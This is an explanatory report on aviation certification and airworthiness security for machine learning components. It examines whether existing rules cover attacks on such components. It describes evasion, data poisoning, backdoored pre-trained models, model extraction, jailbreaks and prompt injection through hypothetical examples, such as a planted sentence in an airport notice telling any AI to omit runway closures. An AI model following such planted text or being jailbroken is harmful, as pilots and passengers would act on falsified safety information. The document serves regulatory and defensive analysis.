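# Certifying machine learning components against deliberate attack in aircraft and other safety-critical systems

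## What is being certified, and how can someone attack it?

In aircraft certification, a public authority checks that an aircraft design meets the safety rules before the aircraft enters service. Manufacturers now propose to include machine learning (ML) components in their designs. The behaviour of these components comes from training on data rather than from written rules; an example is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. An ML component can go wrong by accident, but a person can also make it go wrong on purpose, for instance by placing a specially designed pattern where the camera will see it. Aviation deals with accidental failure through one process and with deliberate electronic attack through another, the airworthiness security process. Engineers developed both for equipment that people had specified in detail.

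### The type certificate

The central approval in certification is the type certificate. It applies to a design, so every aeroplane built to that design depends on it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants type certificates, and its *Original Design Approval Process* limits them to aircraft, engines and propellers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 21.41*, the certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has granted type certificates since 2003.

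The authority approves a camera or computer as part of an aircraft design, or as a later change to one, and does not give it a type certificate of its own. The authority therefore judges the component as installed, doing a particular job. The same runway-finding network might be nearly harmless if it only draws a box on a display, but dangerous if it steers the autopilot.

EASA's *From idea to the sky* describes four stages of certification. EASA first settles the certification basis, the set of rules that will apply to the aircraft. It then agrees with the manufacturer on a means of compliance for each rule, which is a method EASA accepts for showing that the design meets the rule. Next, the manufacturer produces the evidence, which can come from analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests (EASA, *Aircraft certification*), while EASA's experts review documents and watch some of the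 tests. If the evidence satisfies them, EASA issues the certificate. The process usually takes five to seven years for a large aeroplane. The American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities then validate EASA's certificates, and EASA validates theirs.

When a design has a feature that the existing rules do not fully cover, EASA writes special conditions for it. It did so for a new fuel tank in the rear fuselage of the Airbus A321XLR, in a project that took more than 400 joint technical meetings and 900 hours of test flying. Engineers already know how to test how a fuel tank behaves in a crash or a fire, but the regulator and the manufacturer still have to work out what would be a convincing test for an ML component.

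### Grading failures

Section 25.1309 of the US regulations is the central safety rule for equipment on large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one accepted way of meeting it, in which the manufacturer identifies every failure condition and grades each by severity. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, or on the people in or around it, to which one or more failures or errors contribute. More severe failure conditions must be rarer.

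| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
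| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

The probability is an average over the fleet: the number of times analysts expect the condition to occur in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the hours those aeroplanes will fly. A thousand aeroplanes flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours. At one in a billion, the expected number of occurrences of any one catastrophic condition in all that time is 0.09. (Small aeroplanes have less demanding targets.)

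The FAA recounts the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority, then certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a budget of one in ten million for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared budget proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the budget, or one in a billion. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982.

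No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA treats a calculated probability as support for engineering judgement, not a replacement for it. In the calculation, an analyst must allow for external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of an external event "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts".

### Why software must trace to requirements

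Software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or writing it, and engineers have no good way to put a rate on such failures, as they can for wear in a pump. The FAA notes that engineers can find these mistakes in a simple system by testing everything it can do, but a complex system has too many states to test. Regulators address this with development assurance, a disciplined process meant to catch errors during development.

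Airborne software usually follows DO-178C, a standard from the American industry body RTCA whose European equivalent is ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance. The standard has five design assurance levels, one for each severity of failure condition, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect (Mobility Engineering, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*). DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority, says the worst credible failure determines the level. Higher levels have more objectives to satisfy. A level therefore describes how rigorous the work must be, not a measured failure rate, though people often talk as if it were one.

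Much of that rigour lies in tracing. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), every system requirement at level A must be traceable down through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code and tests, and every piece of source code must be traceable back up to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the applicant, even if it works perfectly. For example, if a requirement is that a warning sounds when the aeroplane is low with its wheels up, a reviewer can trace it to the lines of code that compare the height with a threshold, and can trace those lines back to the requirement.

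A requirement for a trained network cannot be traced to particular weights. The weights, often millions of numbers, determine the network's behaviour, and an automatic procedure adjusted them together until the network's answers on the training examples were good enough. The requirement is also hard to break down. "Find the runway" is easy to write, but nobody can turn it into a full set of rules about edges, paint, rain and glare, which is why the engineers used training. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, is more cautious, saying that such behaviour is hard to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements.

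Zietsman also emphasizes non-determinism, meaning that an AI system may give different answers to the same input. Language models do this as people commonly run them, but a typical vision network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same picture every time. The tracing problem would remain even if every model were repeatable.

This loss is worse for security than it may look. If a dishonest programmer adds a secret function to conventional software, tracing gives reviewers a fair chance of catching it, because the extra lines serve no requirement. A secret function in a trained network consists of numbers like all the others, so reviewers can't pick it out this way.

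*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown ML to be compatible with the conventional process up to level C for a few applications, including a runway sign classifier. According to the paper, standard verification is not enough above level C.

Christensen and colleagues studied an exception, ACAS X, the next generation of airborne collision avoidance. It chooses its advice from a precomputed table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. Using simplified open-source versions of the system, Christensen and colleagues ran the network on every point of the table's grid and stored the right answer wherever the network erred. Their best networks reproduced at least 97%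 of the table, and adding a compact list of corrections made the output match the original at every grid point. The method works because the table already specifies all the right answers, and no such table exists for pictures of runways.

### Components that developers have proposed

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes, as a worked case, a visual landing guidance system that the agency studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. The system looks for the runway in camera images and helps guide the aircraft towards it. Daedalean has also developed a camera-based system to detect nearby air traffic.

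Boeing and EASA have worked on an experimental system that taxies an aeroplane. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, it receives the ground controller's spoken clearance by ordinary radio, reads it back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it, for instance from the gate to the runway. A laser scanner detects obstacles, and cameras can be added to identify them. The crew monitor the system and can disconnect it at any time.

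Decision aids for pilots are more recent. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on the ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a competition at its AI Days in Cologne in September 2026. One was FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps a crew organise information, compare options and notice what is uncertain. Its name comes from a checklist that pilots already use: facts, options, risks, decision, execution, check. In a brochure for investors, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, the company promises analysis of live operational data and integration with air traffic control communication, but gives no details of the underlying model. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

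EASA classifies these systems by how much they leave to the human. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI cooperates with a person and may act automatically under human oversight, as the taxiing system would. Level 3 AI operates with little or no human involvement in real time.

### The attacks

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks. The aviation examples below are illustrations, not reports of incidents.

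In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input to make a trained model give a wrong output, without changing the model. The attacker starts from an input *x* for which the model *f* gives the right answer *y*, and searches for a change *δ*, no larger than some limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is no longer *y*. For example, someone might paint a pattern on the ground near a runway that pilots would take for old markings, but that causes the landing guidance network to place the runway several metres to one side of its true position.

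An attack on the taxiing system counts as evasion if the attacker shapes the sound so that the pilots hear one taxiway and the speech recogniser outputs another. Imitating a controller over the radio and reading out a false clearance is not evasion, because the recogniser would identify the words correctly and the clearance would deceive a human crew too.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data, or with a pre-trained model that the developer builds on, so that the finished model misbehaves. A subcontractor's employee who labels pictures for a traffic detector could mark every aircraft with a certain tail design as empty sky. The detector might then miss only those aircraft and still pass its tests with good scores, and nobody would have a reason to suspect a problem unless the test pictures included that tail design.

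In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by feeding it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy that behaves much like the original. For example, someone could buy a second-hand landing guidance unit, show it a few hundred thousand runway pictures on a workbench and use its outputs to train a usable imitation. This doesn't endanger a flight directly, but it lets the attacker test evasion attacks in private, as often as they like, and use only the most effective one at an airport.

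In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them against its operator's intent. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between the two. For example, a cockpit assistant might summarise notices about airports along the route. An attacker who can get text into one of those notices could add a sentence telling any AI system to leave runway closures out of its summary. Pilots who asked the assistant an ordinary question would then receive a summary with the closure missing.

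A jailbreak is an input from the user that makes a model break the restrictions placed on it. For example, a mechanic in a hurry might get a maintenance assistant to give a shortcut that the airline has prohibited it from giving, by telling it that they are writing a training scenario together.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who writes the attacking text, though people often confuse them because both can consist of a few persuasive sentences. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and an airline knows its pilots and mechanics and can train, supervise or discipline them. In a prompt injection, the text comes from a third party, the user is among the victims, and the airline may never learn who the attacker was.

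## How does aviation certify aircraft against deliberate electronic attack?

For decades, designers protected an aircraft's safety-critical computers mainly by giving them no physical or data connection to other systems, so an outsider had no electronic route to them. Blecken, Hintze and God (2024) explain in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* that this stopped being practical once airlines wanted connected systems. Their example is the motor in a business-class seat. If the seat reports data about wear, the airline can replace the motor before it breaks, but the data has to travel through the aircraft's network to a computer that analyses it, and then perhaps to the motor's manufacturer on the ground. An attacker could use the same links to get into the network.

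Attackers can also reach an aircraft's computers through loadable software. *In-Service Aircraft Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2019) notes that airlines save time and money by sending new files to the computers on board. Those files can carry an attacker's changes as well as the manufacturer's.

### Why the safety rule was not enough

The FAA's guidance on rule 25.1309 leaves sabotage out of the external events that a safety analysis must allow for. Adding it to the list would not have worked, because the analysis relies on failures being independent. Suppose two computers can each do the same job, and each fails about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, which is well below the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But if somebody loads the same altered file into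 both computers, they will fail together, and multiplying the two probabilities will no longer give the chance of losing both.

The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures also covers failures with a shared cause, because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. But analysts look for shared causes such as a common power supply, not for a person who has studied the design to defeat both computers.

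Attacks, like software errors, have no natural rate of occurrence. There are no records of an attack that no one has tried, and an attacker who succeeds once may repeat the attack the next day on every aircraft of the same type.

The FAA also applies 25.1309 only to an aeroplane in service, which includes routine maintenance between flights but not shop maintenance or storage. An attacker may well prefer the excluded periods, because software altered in the hangar can cause harm weeks later in flight.

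### From special conditions to CS 25.1319

Authorities first addressed deliberate electronic attack one aircraft type at a time, through special conditions. Blecken and colleagues give the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 as examples. EASA's version, titled "Information Security Protection of Aircraft Systems and Networks", required the applicant to assess how security threats to those systems could affect safety. According to DASA's *Cyber Security*, the FAA wrote special conditions for "connected aircraft", in which one main network links flight-critical avionics with passenger information and entertainment. These conditions appear on the type certificate data sheet and require the operator to take protective action.

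This approach made it hard for outsiders to tell what an authority had checked. DASA, writing around 2021, could not determine what the FAA had considered for each aircraft, so it told Australian applicants that they could not rely on an earlier FAA certification to show that an aircraft was protected. Special conditions are also meant for unusual features, and connectivity was no longer unusual. FlightGlobal quoted EASA as saying that all recently designed large aircraft were potentially sensitive to such threats.

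EASA took part in an FAA advisory group that reported on the subject in August 2016. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/006/R* (2020), the agency proposed European rules in February 2019, received 287 comments and adopted the rules in June 2020. The decision added security provisions to the specifications for large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines, propellers, auxiliary power units and standard items of equipment. The FAA had not added an equivalent to its published codes when DASA wrote.

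CS 25.1319, the new provision for large aeroplanes, requires the manufacturer to protect equipment, systems and networks, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", against intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEI) that may harm the safety of the aeroplane. IUEI is aviation's term for deliberate electronic attack. The manufacturer must show that it has identified and assessed the security risks and mitigated them "as necessary". It must also supply procedures that keep the protections working in service.

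The rule covers less than what people usually mean by cybersecurity. The guidance published with EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* gives the example of a device that processes passengers' credit cards. Protecting it may matter a great deal to the airline, but EASA leaves that to the airline and does not review it for certification. The rule also excludes physical attacks, such as smashing an avionics box with a hammer.

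CS 25.1319 uses the phrase "as necessary" instead of a number comparable to one in a billion, so the applicant chooses the protection and EASA decides whether it is good enough. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one acceptable method, and an applicant may use another if EASA accepts it. Under AMC 20-42, the assessment succeeds if the systems have no identifiable vulnerabilities or if nobody can exploit the vulnerabilities to produce an unacceptable effect. The second is the more realistic aim for a large aeroplane full of software.

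### The standards and the security plan

AMC 20-42 relies on three standards that the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart RTCA wrote together. The European and American versions have different numbers but the same technical content. According to *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (Lomas, 2025), a blog post for a security testing company, ED-202A (DO-326A) covers what to certify, ED-203A (DO-356A) covers how to certify it, and ED-204A (DO-355A) covers what to do once the aircraft is in service.

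ED-202A describes the airworthiness security process, which runs alongside design work and the safety assessment. Engineers assess security for the whole aircraft first and then for each system. They pass the results to the developers of individual software and hardware items.

In a hypothetical example, a mechanic plugs an airline's maintenance laptop into a port on a large aeroplane and loads a new version of the flight control software. The aeroplane has three flight control computers, all running the same software.

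The manufacturer begins with a Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, which shows how it intends to meet the security requirements. The authority normally has to approve this plan. *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021) describes an exception for cases where the early analysis finds no safety effect, or a minor effect that the authority has agreed to set aside. Altered flight control software could have a much more severe effect, so the laptop needs an approved plan. The plan should include a detailed breakdown of the planned attack tests, so the authority can object before testing starts.

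### Scope and perimeter

Next, the manufacturer's engineers list the assets they have to protect, the interfaces through which an attacker could reach them, and the data that flows between them. Lomas mentions USB and Ethernet ports, as well as debug connections, which engineers use to look inside a circuit board during development and sometimes forget to disable. The engineers also mark the trust boundaries, such as the one between systems that passengers can reach from the cabin and systems that only the pilots can reach.

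The security perimeter is the boundary around the equipment that the manufacturer is protecting. In the laptop example, the three computers, their software and the loading port are inside the perimeter. The airline's laptop and office network are outside it, as is the server from which the laptop downloads its files.

The manufacturer has to make assumptions about that outside world, for example that the airline keeps the laptop in a locked room and lets only trained staff use it. If the aeroplane's safety depends on the locked room, the airline needs to know, so AMC 20-42 has the manufacturer consider such procedures when it writes the maintenance instructions.

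According to GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, DO-356 excludes communication, navigation and surveillance services managed by national agencies, including GPS and air traffic control communications. An aircraft manufacturer can still decide how much its own equipment relies on a GPS signal, even though it can't redesign GPS itself.

### Threat conditions

The engineers then work out what a successful attack could do to the aeroplane. They call each effect a threat condition, the deliberately caused counterpart of a failure condition. They grade both on the same severity scale, so the security team can reuse the safety team's findings. If the safety team has rated the loss of all three flight control computers as catastrophic, the security team gives the same rating to an attack that causes that loss.

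An attacker who controls the file on the laptop could produce several different threat conditions:

- A damaged file that won't start leaves the aeroplane at the gate. The airline loses money, but there is no safety effect if the computers reliably refuse to run it.
- A genuine but outdated version might bring back an old fault that adds a lot to the pilots' workload. That could be a major threat condition.
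- A carefully altered version might behave normally on the ground and then move the control surfaces wrongly during landing. With the same software in all three computers, that would be catastrophic.

Lomas says that ED-203A is required only for systems with threat conditions of major severity or above, though manufacturers may still have reason to examine the others. The damaged file would probably need no further assessment under ED-203A.

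The outdated version is easy to overlook because nothing in the file is malicious. The manufacturer wrote it, tested it and once had it approved, so a check that verifies only the file's origin would accept it.

### How likely is an attack to succeed?

To assess the risk, the engineers describe threat scenarios. Blecken and colleagues explain that a scenario sets out where an attack starts, the vulnerabilities it uses, its path through the systems, any security measures in the way and the resulting threat condition.

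The altered file could reach the aeroplane in at least three ways. Malicious software could infect the laptop while it is connected to the internet. A mechanic could replace the file on purpose. Or somebody could break into the server that distributes the software, and an honest mechanic with a clean laptop would then load the altered file without knowing. A virus scanner on the laptop might help with the first but would do little about the other two.

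Since the engineers can't give an attack a failure rate, they rate how difficult it would be. Lomas describes three factors:

- *Preparation*: can the attacker work from public information, or does the attack need insider knowledge?
- *Window of opportunity*: is the attack possible at any time, or only in certain phases of flight?
- *Execution*: could a layperson do it with standard tools, or does it take an expert with purpose-built equipment?

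The engineers then score the effective protection from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). They have to do this for every route an attacker could take from one piece of equipment to the next, so the work grows quickly as the aircraft gets more connections.

The dishonest mechanic has a good window of opportunity, because handling the laptop is part of the job, but may not know how to alter flight control software convincingly. An outside group might have the expertise but lack the access. Working together would make the attack easier for both, so a sensible assessment has to consider combinations of attackers as well as each kind alone.

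Risk in AMC 20-42 is the combination of how severe the threat condition is and how feasible the attack is. DO-356A has a risk acceptability matrix that relates the two, according to the software vendor Wind River's *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems*. The more severe the outcome, the harder the attack must be for the risk to be acceptable. If an attack takes an expert and inside information, the risk might be acceptable when the worst outcome is extra work for the pilots, but not when the attack could bring down the aeroplane.

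The acceptable level of risk also depends on the kind of aircraft. EASA says a threat condition with a major safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat and the scenario, while the same risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter.

DASA has a different objection to this step. The standards let an applicant stop once the risk falls to the specified level, but Australian workplace safety law requires people to eliminate risks, or else minimise them, as far as is reasonably practicable. If EASA had accepted the risk from the laptop but one more cheap check would reduce it further, the Australian approach would require the applicant to add that check. DASA therefore wants applicants to look again at risks that a foreign authority has already accepted.

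A score of 20 out of 30 is an expert judgement about what attackers know and can do, so it is less reliable than a measurement such as a pump's failure rate. It can also go out of date suddenly. If someone publishes a tool that automates an attack, a layperson can do what used to require an expert, even though nothing on the aircraft has changed.

### Security measures and their assurance levels

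If the flight control computers accept any file in the right format, the risk from the laptop is unacceptable, and the manufacturer has to add protection. The obvious protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the contents of the file, and the computer on the aircraft checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the check fails and the computer does not install it.

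Checking the signature works against all three routes because it detects a change whether it was made on the server, on the laptop or in the mechanic's hands. It does not stop an outdated version from being loaded, because that version's signature is still valid. To prevent that, the computer also needs to compare version numbers and reject older software unless there is special authorisation. A third measure could block all loading unless the aeroplane is on the ground with its engines off.

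ED-203A expresses the confidence a manufacturer needs in each security measure as a security assurance level (SAL), which runs from 0 to 3, with 3 the strongest. The security risk assessment determines the level, and the engineers assign it to the measure. Several measures can protect a single asset. In the example, the signature check prevents an attacker from causing a catastrophe, so it would need a high level, while a measure that only prevents a delay at the gate would not.

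To show that a measure works, a developer must satisfy security assurance objectives, which become more extensive as the SAL rises. Blecken and colleagues count 39 of these objectives in ED-203A, of which 32 apply to individual items of software or hardware. The objectives fall into two groups.

| Group | What the developer has to address | Relation to ordinary development assurance |
|---|---|---|
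| Security development objectives | Security requirements, design and verification | Ordinary development work can cover them if it takes deliberate attack into account, though they may still need extra evidence |
| Security-specific objectives | Identifying vulnerabilities, refutation, deployment, continued monitoring and management | Separate from the objectives for ordinary development |

The SAL is different from the design assurance level in DO-178C, which has no security objectives. The highest DO-178C level gives good evidence that software meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves may be wrong. If the requirement is "install the file that the laptop sends", a program can meet it, with every line of code traced back to it, and still install an attacker's file.

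For this reason the developer also has to consider how somebody might bypass or tamper with a security measure. In the laptop example, an engineer might notice that the debug connection on the circuit board can write straight into memory, which would let an attacker bypass the signature check. The manufacturer then needs another requirement, for instance that the factory permanently disable the connection before delivery.

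### Verification and refutation

The manufacturer now has to show that the measures are effective, partly through conventional testing against requirements. If the computer must reject every file without a valid signature, testers try files whose signatures are missing, damaged or made with the wrong key. The requirement defines the correct result in each case.

In refutation, by contrast, testers start from the attack scenarios and look for behaviour that no requirement covers. Lomas says that they assume the system is insecure unless proven otherwise. According to ED-203A, as quoted by Butcher, refutation can show that unwanted behaviour "has been precluded to an acceptable level of confidence" without testing everything.

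ED-203A includes several activities under this heading. In penetration testing, people try to break in as an attacker would. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs, often by changing valid ones, and watches for unusual behaviour. Static analysis looks for unsafe constructions in the source code, while dynamic analysis observes the software as it runs. Formal proof uses mathematics to show that certain errors cannot occur. Butcher recommends combining them because each misses things that another may catch.

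For the laptop, testers might fuzz the part of the program that reads an incoming file. Suppose they find that the program crashes when the length stated in the file is far greater than its actual length. If the program reads this length before it checks the signature, an attacker can trigger the crash without the secret key. The testers would then have found a way around the signature check, even if the check had passed all its own tests.

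They next have to decide whether the crash is just a bug or also a vulnerability. Butcher explains that a bug becomes a vulnerability if somebody could trigger it, by accident or on purpose, and cause a security breach. The crash may be harmless if the computer simply restarts and rejects the file, but it is very serious if it lets an attacker run their own instructions.

ED-203A warns against deciding too quickly whether a defect is exploitable, since people have known about some defects for years before anyone saw how to attack them. Butcher concludes that calling a bug harmless requires as strong a case as calling it exploitable. He describes four ways to deal with a vulnerability: fix it, put a security measure in front of it, rely on protection elsewhere in the aircraft, or accept it because the risk is low enough. Fixing it is best while the software is still in development, but gets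 harder once the aircraft is in service.

The quality of the testing depends a great deal on the testers' access. Lomas recommends giving them the source code, the documents, contact with the design team and fully representative equipment. A real attacker would start with less but may have years, while the testers may have a few weeks, so the extra access partly makes up for the difference in time.

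Nobody has a very good answer for when to stop refutation testing. Requirements-based testing ends when every requirement has tests and the software passes them, but in refutation there is always another odd input to try. If the testers find nothing, the software may be secure, or the testing may have been poor. Butcher wrote his guidelines for HICLASS, a British aerospace research programme, after an earlier HICLASS report had criticised ED-203A for giving no guidance on how much refutation testing is enough.

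EASA's AMC 20-42 also leaves some discretion over attack testing. It calls for analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews whenever a risk needs mitigation, but for testing from an adversary's point of view only "when necessary". ED-203A, by contrast, has a specific objective for refutation tests. In practice, the plan approved at the start matters a lot because it records how much attack testing the applicant and the authority thought was necessary.

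If the tests reveal a problem, the engineers change the design and reassess the risk, repeating this until every remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer then writes instructions for keeping the protection effective in service. For the laptop, these would cover who may use it, how the airline checks it and how everyone involved looks after the keys.

### Changes to existing aircraft

An approved design usually changes over time. Suppose the airline wants to load the software over a wireless link instead of carrying a laptop to each aeroplane. The file, the signature and the computers could all stay the same, but an attacker would no longer have to reach a port on the aeroplane and might only have to be within range of the antenna. AMC 20-42 also applies to changes of this kind, so the manufacturer or the company making the change has to revisit the assessment.

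EUROCAE published ED-202B, the newest edition of ED-202, on 17 October 2024, as Goebel (2024) reported in *New Publication*. According to EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024), the main changes include a better discussion of the security process and of change impact analysis, which determines how a modification affects the existing security case.

EUROCAE (2024) gave two reasons for the revision when it released the draft for consultation that January. Applicants needed more help classifying changes as minor or major, and they needed to know the minimum work required when a change introduces a security threat to a product originally certified without a security specification. Adding a wireless loader to an older aeroplane is one such change, as there may be no earlier security assessment to update.

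RTCA's *Security* page also sells the American counterpart, DO-326B, alongside DO-326A. In July 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) still listed the "A" editions as the ones that EASA's AMC 20-42 recognises, so an applicant who wants to use ED-202B should agree this with EASA first. ER-042 itself answers common industry questions about applying ED-202B and ED-203A, which suggests that companies have not always found them easy to interpret.

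### Smaller aircraft

The full process would be a heavy burden for the maker of a four-seat aeroplane. For normal-category aeroplanes, EASA's 2020 decision changed only the accepted methods and guidance. The American standards organisation ASTM also has a separate standard, F3532, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*. It covers identifying threats, choosing security measures, assessing the risk and documenting the work. Applicants must ask their authority whether and how they may use it.

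## Do the aviation definitions and risk measures fit attacks on a machine learning component?

CS 25.1319 covers only intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEI). If an attack falls outside that term, the rule doesn't require the applicant to assess it, and neither does the ordinary safety rule, which excludes sabotage. The wording of the definition therefore matters a lot for ML components, because an attacker can mislead them without breaking into anything.

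### The official wording

The FAA's advisory group, whose 2016 report supplied the text of the European rule, took its definition of an IUEI from the RTCA standards. It covers any circumstance or "event with the potential to affect the aircraft due to human action" that results from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or of system interfaces.

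A note at the end of the definition lists what it includes and excludes. In DO-326A, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, the note includes the effects of malware and of outside systems, and excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. A newer version appears in EUROCAE's *Guidance on Security Event Management* (2022) and in ASTM's small-aeroplane standard, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*. It adds "forged data" to the inclusions and excludes electromagnetic disturbance in general, not only jamming. Including forged data helps the definition cover attacks on ML components, since many of them consist of feeding a model false input.

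The FAA group also explained the term word by word. *Intentional* refers to whoever created the attack. If a mechanic plugs in a USB stick without knowing it carries malware, the event still counts, because whoever wrote the malware acted on purpose. *Unauthorised* means the system's definition does not permit the event. *Electronic* means "digital, not electrical", so a digital attack through an analogue connection counts, but an analogue attack on digital hardware does not.

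An act can be unauthorised in this sense without being unlawful, according to a slide in *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA*, training material from EU-LAC APP, a European and Latin American aviation partnership.

People in the industry have disputed these limits. The first edition of ED-202 (2010) covered both intentional and unintentional human action, but EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014) narrowed this to intentional interaction. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) records that the aircraft maker Bombardier asked for unintentional acts to be included again. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that jamming could still be a major threat to individual products. EASA rejected both requests. On jamming, it cited the consensus of the FAA group and the standards bodies.

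EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) still uses the term IUEI. The FAA's proposed drone rules would also require manufacturers to protect against IUEI, according to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a summary by the law firm Crowell.

### Who counts as trusted

The assessment can leave out an attack that meets the definition. Before rating any risks, the applicant describes the security environment, which is the people, organisations and outside systems that interact with the aircraft, and decides which of them to trust. The FAA group printed one manufacturer's list as an example, and several regulators had accepted the method behind it. That manufacturer trusted the flight deck, airports, airlines, suppliers, maintenance organisations, air traffic control and GPS. It did not trust passengers, the cabin, portable devices such as maintenance laptops, or any internet-type data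 link. Under this method, the applicant does not have to consider further threats from anything it trusts.

This is a sensible way to limit the work for conventional equipment, but an attack on an ML component could start at any of several trusted parties on the list. The FAA group warned that wrong assumptions about the security environment could leave relevant threats out of the analysis.

### Six attacks against the definition

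The verdicts below come from applying the wording and the FAA group's explanations to six hypothetical attacks. EASA or the FAA could decide differently in a real project.

| Attack | Is it an IUEI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone paints a pattern near a runway, and a landing guidance network puts the runway in the wrong place | Arguable, probably excluded | Paint is a physical means, and the attacker sends the aeroplane no digital data. On the other side, the pattern works only by exploiting a weakness in software. |
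| Someone imitates a controller by radio, and an automatic taxiing system obeys | Arguable | A false clearance resembles forged data, but it is speech on a channel that the designers meant the system to obey. |
| Someone plants text in a notice to pilots, and a cockpit assistant follows it as an instruction | Covered if they forged or altered the notice; arguable if they had the right to submit it | Altering a notice is unauthorised modification of information. A person entitled to submit the notice has used an authorised channel. |
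| Someone poisons a training set | Covered if they altered it without permission; arguable for an authorised labeller or a public source | Training data is information, and tampering with it can affect the aircraft later. A labeller has permission to change labels. |
| Someone tampers with a pre-trained model that the developer builds on | Covered | This is unauthorised modification of information, and the result behaves much like malware that waits for a trigger. |
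| A pilot or mechanic jailbreaks an assistant | Arguable, probably excluded if they mean no harm | The user has authority to use the assistant and types into the box provided. |

Whether an attack using the painted pattern counts as an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) depends on how the attacker delivers the pattern and hardly at all on its effect. If somebody tapped the cable between the camera and the network and inserted a picture of the pattern, that would clearly be an IUEI. If they painted the same pattern on the ground, the network would receive nearly the same numbers and make the same mistake. According to GlobalSpec's description, DO-356 leaves physical attacks to aviation security documents such as Annex 17 of the international civil aviation convention. Airport security may well stop someone from painting the pattern on the runway, but it's less likely to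 stop them from painting it in a field under the approach path.

The false clearance travels by radio, but an impostor's voice on an ordinary aviation frequency is an analogue signal until the speech recogniser turns it into data. The FAA group's examples of IUEI include a similar case, imitating a real system to deceive an authorised user. Under EUROCAE's 2022 guidance, spoofing communication and navigation signals is an attack even if nobody has compromised the avionics. But that guidance is about handling security events, and a manufacturer that trusts air traffic control could still leave the false clearance out of its certification assessment. The ASTM *Standard Practice* also does not call for aeroplane-specific evaluation of functions that rely on trusted service providers, such as satellite navigation.

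Suppose an employee of a construction company reports a crane near an airport and plants a sentence addressed to AI systems in the report. The company has the right to report the crane and used the proper channel, and each computer passed the text along as designed. An authority would still have good grounds for calling this an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), because the FAA group's examples include misusing a designed function to cause harm, but the applicant would first have to think of the attack.

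Poisoning fits the definition even if it happens years before the aeroplane flies and on another continent, because the FAA group said that an attack can start anywhere and included malware that waits for a particular event. It is harder to decide whether the attacker acted without permission. An attacker might post misleading pictures on a public website, where the developer later collects them. The attacker has then altered nobody else's data, and the developer chose to use the pictures.

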